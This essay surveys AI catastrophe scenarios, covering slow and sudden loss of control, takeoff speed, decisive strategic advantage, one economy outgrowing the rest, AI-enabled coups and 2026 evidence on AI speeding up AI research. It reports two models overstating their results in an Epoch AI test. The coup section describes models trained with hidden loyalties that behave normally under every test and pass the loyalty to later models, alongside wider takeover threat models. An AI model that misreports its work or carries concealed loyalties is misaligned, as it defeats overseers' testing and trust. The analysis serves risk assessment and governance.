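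He proposes the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's responses to an AI they *expect* become strong enough to redirect its development. A false rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A prediction of superintelligence could instead make itself false, if it frightened people into stopping the research. The decisive event might then be a political revolt before anyone had built the technology.

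Jedlička is right that the scenarios need more forces that could slow or stop a catastrophe, but he overstates how passive society is in them. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes temporary recoveries. Christiano expects popular movements for reform and thinks some states may halt AI and then fall behind economically and militarily. In Critch's story, people demand a shutdown.

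The checks on a gradual loss of human control can also fail. The machine-breakers did little to stop mechanisation, and Kulveit and his co-authors expect AI-run security forces to make revolt harder. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to develop along different paths. A region that kept more human control could serve as an example to others, unless competition forced it to give up that control.

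### When the outcome is settled

To judge when each story is decided, it is better to ask when the informed observer used to define lock-in would become sure of the ending than to look for the most dramatic event. This is because Kasirzadeh's slow collapse still needs a trigger, and Sable's sudden takeover follows a long preparation.

Suppose a company trains an AI that has a 30 per cent chance of acquiring dangerous goals, and that would certainly defeat humanity if it did. The training settles the outcome, but if the AI then waits two years to attack, people only find out when it does. In this case, Yudkowsky and Soares's single try would be the training, and nobody would have noticed at the time that it was decisive.

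Suppose ten companies will each train such an AI, none can stop the others, and their risks are independent. The chance that at least one AI is dangerous is about 97 per cent. The outcome of any one training run would then matter little, because even if it goes well, another will probably go badly. A sudden catastrophe could therefore result from a gradual failure to cooperate. The decisive period would be earlier, when the companies or their governments could still have agreed not to race.

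How much a trigger affects the long-run outcome depends on how long the danger would have lasted without it. Suppose a society faces a 20 per cent chance each year of a blackout that would destroy it. If it stays this fragile for ten years, it has about an 89 per cent chance of collapse, so the blackout mostly determines when it collapses. If engineers will finish making the grid safe after three years, the chance is about 49 per cent, and whether a blackout strikes before then largely determines whether the society survives.

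In Christiano's route, the point of no return probably comes when people depend on AI systems that they can't trust or replace. A later war might only reveal that this point had passed. Kulveit's account may include no comparable event, since each lost job or automated ministry reduces people's influence only slightly. The whole process could still count as a decisive moment if it took fifty years and its result lasted for millions of years.

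Critch's account raises more doubt about contingency. If competition would lead to the same result whichever companies took part, people could change the outcome only by changing the rules of competition. If nobody could have changed those rules, the disaster would have no decisive moment, however quickly it happened.

### Guarding one event or staying resilient

Kasirzadeh recommends different defences for the two routes. Against a sudden takeover, she favours central control like the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans. Against a slow collapse, she wants many bodies to watch different parts of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do. She would combine the two, with central oversight of the most advanced AI and separate monitoring of its effects.

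Effort at one moment may not be enough if the danger is spread over many years. If all the danger comes from a single launch with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, halving the risk of that launch halves the total risk. But if society faces a 2 per cent risk every year for fifty years, the total chance of disaster is about 64 per cent. Halving the risk in one year lowers that total by less than half a percentage point, while halving it every year lowers the total to about 40 per cent.

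*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly treats gradual loss of control as having no single defining event. It concludes that much of the protection must come after developers release their systems, through care in how society adopts AI and support for people who can no longer earn a living. Vredenburgh suggests adapting the stress tests that central banks use to check whether banks could survive a sudden shock. Nobody has yet worked out how to test a whole society this way, but a city could begin by checking how long its hospitals and water supply would keep working if their AI systems stopped.

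It is hard to decide when caution is justified if the danger builds up from many small choices. Suppose each of 1,000 new uses of AI adds a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each use may seem well worth the risk, but together they bring the chance to about 9.5 per cent. Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should avoid a serious enough chance of very grave harm, but Vredenburgh notes that the principle doesn't specify whether to judge one use or all 1,000. Politicians who judge them one at a time may never find a reason to stop. She also warns against allowing accidents in the hope that one will frighten people into a ban, because this would use the victims as a means to protect others. The accident might also be too small to prompt a ban, or so large that people don't survive it.

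Critch thinks both kinds of defence are necessary, so developers should make individual AI systems safe and governments should reduce the competitive pressure that leads companies and countries to give up control. He illustrates this with a "flash war", in which two countries deter each other with automatic retaliation until one system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. Better software would make the malfunction rarer. Putting people in charge of the launch might not help if they had orders to retaliate whenever the system reported an attack, so the countries would also need a way to back down.

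The two defences can conflict. If only one closely guarded project is allowed to build advanced AI, fewer groups can make a fatal mistake, but everyone may come to depend on the same systems, and whoever runs the project gains enormous power. If dozens of groups build different systems, a single fault is less likely to bring down everything, but one of the groups is more likely to launch something disastrous. Some precautions help in either case. A power grid that engineers can run by hand would be harder for a hostile AI to seize and easier to restart after a blackout.

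## Whether one actor could use AI to pull ahead of all others

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that one project's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage depends mainly on its lead over its nearest rival and on the length of the takeoff, the time AI takes to get from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A project with a six-month lead would finish a three-month takeoff before any rival started. In a ten-year takeoff, it would be only a twentieth of the way through when the runner-up started, and others would have years to copy its methods or join forces against it.

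*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes Bostrom's three categories of AI takeoff: fast (minutes to days), moderate (months to years) and slow (decades to centuries). In past races for important technologies, the leader had usually been a few months to a few years ahead, so he thought a fast takeoff would probably leave one project alone in front, while a moderate one might or might not. He considered a slow takeoff unlikely.

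He expected speed because of a feedback loop, which he summed up as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Once AI does most of this work, each improvement increases the optimisation power available for the next. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Real AI would hit some limit first. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) also objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a measurable way.

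*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" that relies on the same loop. Once AI does all the research, the best AI makes the fastest progress, so even a small lead keeps growing until nobody can close it.

But a better AI doesn't automatically defeat a slightly worse one. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that there may be no fixed level of ability that brings dominance, because dominance depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that military strength may still depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that the leader might have to be far enough ahead to undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrent. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, but that lead wasn't enough to give it lasting dominance.

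### Whether progress would be explosive

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough evidence for growth as fast as Bostrom describes. Rapid growth often levels off. A model from 1960 fitted past world population well, but predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.

One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research produced more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took 18 times as much research as at the start.

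This needn't stop an intelligence explosion, because better AI also supplies more researchers. Suppose each improvement lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, and the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it takes three quarters as long, and ten doublings take less than four years. If each needs three times as much, it takes one and a half times as long, and ten take about 113 years. An explosion therefore requires the research needed to grow by less than a factor of two each time.

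Thorstad's own figure for chips points to explosive growth, because an 18-fold rise in research effort over about 21 doublings is only about 14 per cent per doubling. AI software may be much less favourable than chips, and doubling the number of researchers rarely halves the time needed. Still, falling research productivity is a weaker objection than it first appears.

His point about bottlenecks is better. If AI could do nine tenths of a process instantly and the last tenth took as long as before, the process would be only ten times as fast. Someone still has to mine materials, build factories and generate power. He also notes that transistor counts rose 33 million times in fifty years, yet few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only steady gains.

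Experiments could be another bottleneck. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a superintelligent agent solved an easy research problem 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one, and a hard problem full of false leads 7.5 times as fast. The superintelligent agent took 12 steps on the easy problem and 13 on the hard one, so the gap widened only because the ordinary agent wasted time on the hard problem. In the physical world, each test takes a minimum time however clever the experimenter is.

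That counts against a takeoff lasting days, but less against a decisive advantage, which depends on relative speed. A rival without the superintelligent agent would need nearly a hundred steps to solve the hard problem, while the leader needed 13.

### A slower takeoff

Christiano has long doubted that a single company could get so far ahead. In the discussion below Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), he considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If it became a thousand times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times it would have only a modest share of world output. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal everyone else's. But he thought a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if AI research unexpectedly went, almost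 overnight, from a small part of the economy to most of its value.

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that one actor could pull ahead even in a slower transition. He accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times as fast. He argued that at any time since that revolution began, a country 30 years ahead in technology could have conquered everyone else, because new warships and aircraft repeatedly made older fleets useless. If everything happens 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years should be enough. Leads that long are common in technology. He thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project would be able to take over in such a world.

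Christiano replied that a company that hoards its inventions can't stay ahead. It needs chips, energy and other companies' inventions, so a rival that traded for them would soon overtake it.

Kokotajlo later wrote in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had made a different mistake, confusing a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose one project has 100 secret ideas and its rival finds 100 ideas a year, so the rival is a year behind. If public research then speeds up until the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, those 100 secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead. The leader has to collect secrets ten times as fast just to stay a year ahead. He concluded that holding a three-year lead throughout such a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

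This correction greatly weakens the 2019 argument when progress is widely shared, but it doesn't apply to a project that makes most of its own progress. Kokotajlo still thinks a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research when takeoff began could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano has agreed that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about companies. Kokotajlo imagines a company taking over a government from within rather than fighting it.

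### How one economy could outgrow the rest

A country might not have to fight anyone to pull ahead of all others. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country leading in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output.

Under ordinary exponential growth, it couldn't do so just by starting ahead. If two economies both grow at the same rate g, each follows

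dY/dt = gY

where Y is output, and an economy that starts twice as large stays twice as large. AI that can do physical as well as mental work might change this, because a country could use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output and more inventions. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. A simple version is

dY/dt = Y²

which has the solution Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − Y₀t), where Y₀ is output at the start. The table shows what happens to a lead of 2 to 1. The units of time are arbitrary.

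| Time | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 to 1 |
| 0.49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 to 1 |

The smaller economy follows the same path as the larger one, half a unit of time later. It reaches 2, the larger economy's starting output, at time 0.5. The lead in time stays constant while the lead in output becomes enormous. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is always three seconds behind.

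The larger economy can't really become infinite at time 0.5, because its growth would slow as it ran out of energy, land or new ideas. The smaller economy would then catch up, unless the larger one had used its temporary lead to take resources that nobody else could reach, such as most of the sun's energy.

Trade changes who counts as the leader. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest traded freely with one another and had the same technology, they would be the larger economy in the table and would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to be sure of outgrowing everyone else. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. By analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution, he thinks an AI lead might raise the American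 share alone to about 70 per cent.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But even if a break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained. If its economy then doubled every year, it would recover in less than two years. The leader could also threaten to cut off trade to get better terms.

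Davidson is much less sure about the spread of technology. Followers can grow quickly by copying, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training methods. A single graph in OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, showing how the model's results improved with more computing, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Anyone who can buy a robot can also take it apart to learn how it works.

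The leading country's companies would also want to sell abroad. An American AI company could earn a lot by telling German workers how to build better robots in existing factories, but those robots would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block its companies' profitable sales all over the world. Davidson thinks that would take a large, well-coordinated effort, which might come from a coalition acting against authoritarian countries or from a small group that had seized power.

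Stealing secrets could become harder, though. One comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that once AI systems do all the research, no human may know the important secrets, which would leave spies with no one to recruit. Secrets could still leak in other ways, such as through products, which have to be sold to earn money.

Members of a winning bloc would also have reason to worry about one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the other 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer not to form the bloc. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and that a single country's government could forbid a part of its economy from breaking away.

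He deliberately leaves out the use of force. A country that expected to fall hopelessly behind might hack or bomb the leader's data centres. This is a serious gap, because the risk of such an attack would be greatest early on, when the leader was only slightly ahead and its rivals could still hope to stop it.

A company would find it harder to pull ahead than a country would. In Davidson's example, a company first gains a monopoly on the best AI, then acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake everyone else in nine months, it would have to double this capital every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson originally expected early doublings to take about a year, but he has since become more open to faster ones because better software might arrive before the factories. A government would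 also have to let a private company acquire the means to overpower it.

### Taking over a state with fewer helpers

A company that captures a government, as Kokotajlo describes, doesn't have to outgrow anyone. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could make seizing power this way easier. People who overthrow governments have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the country running, and any of these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, but troops would not storm the parliament building, and the attempt collapsed within three days.

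Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has a 2 per cent chance of betraying it. If they decide independently, the plot has less than a 2 per cent chance of staying secret. With ten people and the same risk from each, the chance is about 82 per cent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could reduce the number of people needed to seize power. The first is through AI systems that are openly loyal to a leader. A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that follow the president's orders, perhaps saying that this saves money or is needed to keep up with a rival country. Once enough of the army is automated, the president no longer has to persuade anyone to break the law.

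An AI's loyalty could also be secret. A few people at an AI company might train a model to serve them while behaving normally in every test. If that model helped design later ones, it could pass on its hidden loyalty. Armies and ministries would then install the systems themselves, and the plotters could wait until their AI controlled enough weapons to seize power.

Finally, a small group might be the only people with access to the most capable AI. They could set millions of copies to work on hacking, new weapons, propaganda or political strategy, while everyone else used weaker models or none. A lead over other developers matters most in this case. A group inside one laboratory that was a year ahead of other developers might be able to take over a country, even if that country had no such lead over its rivals.

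They recommend that developers and governments agree on rules against AI helping with coups and build those rules into their AI systems. Independent experts could check models for hidden loyalties, several groups of people could have access to the strongest AI, and armies could buy systems from more than one developer. Military robots could also refuse clearly illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do.

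The argument is convincing about where the old safeguard comes from, but nobody has attempted such a coup, so there is no record of how often one would work. The first route also takes time. While an army relied mostly on people, soldiers could still refuse orders, and opponents who saw a president replacing them with obedient machines would have a reason to act. Secret loyalties would avoid that warning only if the plotters could hide them from everyone who tests the models. A coup in one country would decide the world's future only if that country could then dominate the others, or if similar coups succeeded elsewhere.

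### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

There is now conflicting evidence on the feedback loop that Bostrom described. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company's internal measure of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

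AI can write most of the code without speeding up research much, because people still have to choose what to try and experiments have to run. If coding takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 22 per cent faster.

By the end of November the company's account had changed. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if the effect became noticeable only that autumn. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and Kavukcuoglu may have been promoting Google's rapid releases.

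The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked AI models to devise a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Two models that had never seen the human method ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it. The test covered only one discovery, and both models that failed now have stronger successors.

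The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario "AI 2027", reads the recent evidence very differently. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) relies mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that estimate is right, and what Google DeepMind found about itself in October is also right, the speed-up may be uneven. A developer that sped up while the others didn't would be in the position that Bostrom's argument requires.

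### How far apart the developers are

No developer has visibly pulled ahead of all others among the models that people can use. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the testing company Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. By 18 November, Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The best freely downloadable models are Chinese and are some months behind the leading models.

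Gaps on particular tests can be larger. Anthropic reported in November that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 per cent of a set of real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional, compared with about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released a stronger model the same month, so a large difference in scores can mean a lead of only weeks.

Public models may also be a poor guide to what developers have internally. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A company could be well ahead without outsiders knowing, or could look further ahead than it is because it releases its best model early.

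Suppose the leading laboratory is actually two months ahead of its rivals. If every laboratory began to improve its AI ten times as fast and the leader stayed two months ahead, its lead would equal 20 months of progress at today's pace. If the leader instead had only as many secrets as it has now, its lead would shrink to about six days. Today's small gaps are reassuring mainly if researchers keep moving between companies, publishing their work and copying one another.

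### Fast progress and exclusive progress

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI will do all the work of human experts. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026) reports a similar change by the forecasting group Sentinel. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel explained why he shortened his forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), citing AI's rapid progress in mathematics. The researcher Ege Erdil said in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026) that he expects a longer wait.

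| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI able to replace the best human AI researchers probably arrives in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown; 35–65% chance that AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI in about 2028, previously 2031 |
| Patel | AI matches the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030 |
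| Erdil | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

The rows measure slightly different things. An AI that outperforms every AI researcher might still be unable to run a factory. This is partly why someone could accept both the first forecast and Erdil's date for full automation. None of the forecasts settles whether one developer would reach either milestone alone.

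Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on these dates. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will end in superintelligence.

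If hospitals, armies and power companies take years to change how they work, the country with the best AI would gain from it slowly, and rivals would have time to copy the technology. The country that reorganised fastest might also gain more than the one that invented most. But some actors could avoid the delay. A developer can use AI in its own research at once, and a president who controls the army's budget may not need to wait for anyone else to adopt AI.

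Fast AI progress does not necessarily put one actor ahead of all others. If five companies in three countries went from human-level AI to superintelligence within the same year, the world might change more in that year than in the previous century, yet none of them could dictate terms to the others. One actor can also pull ahead slowly, without an intelligence explosion. If one country's economy grew by 10 per cent a year and an equally large rival's by 4 per cent, the first would be more than nine times as large after 40 years. A bloc might gain a similar lead by keeping advanced chips from its rivals.

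A deliberate slowdown could change the gap between developers as well as the speed of progress. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. The United States and China would agree to a slowdown that each could verify, and several companies in several countries would improve their AI gradually. If the leader alone broke the agreement, it would gain the long lead that the agreement was meant to prevent, whereas rivals that broke it while the leader complied would catch up or pass the leader.
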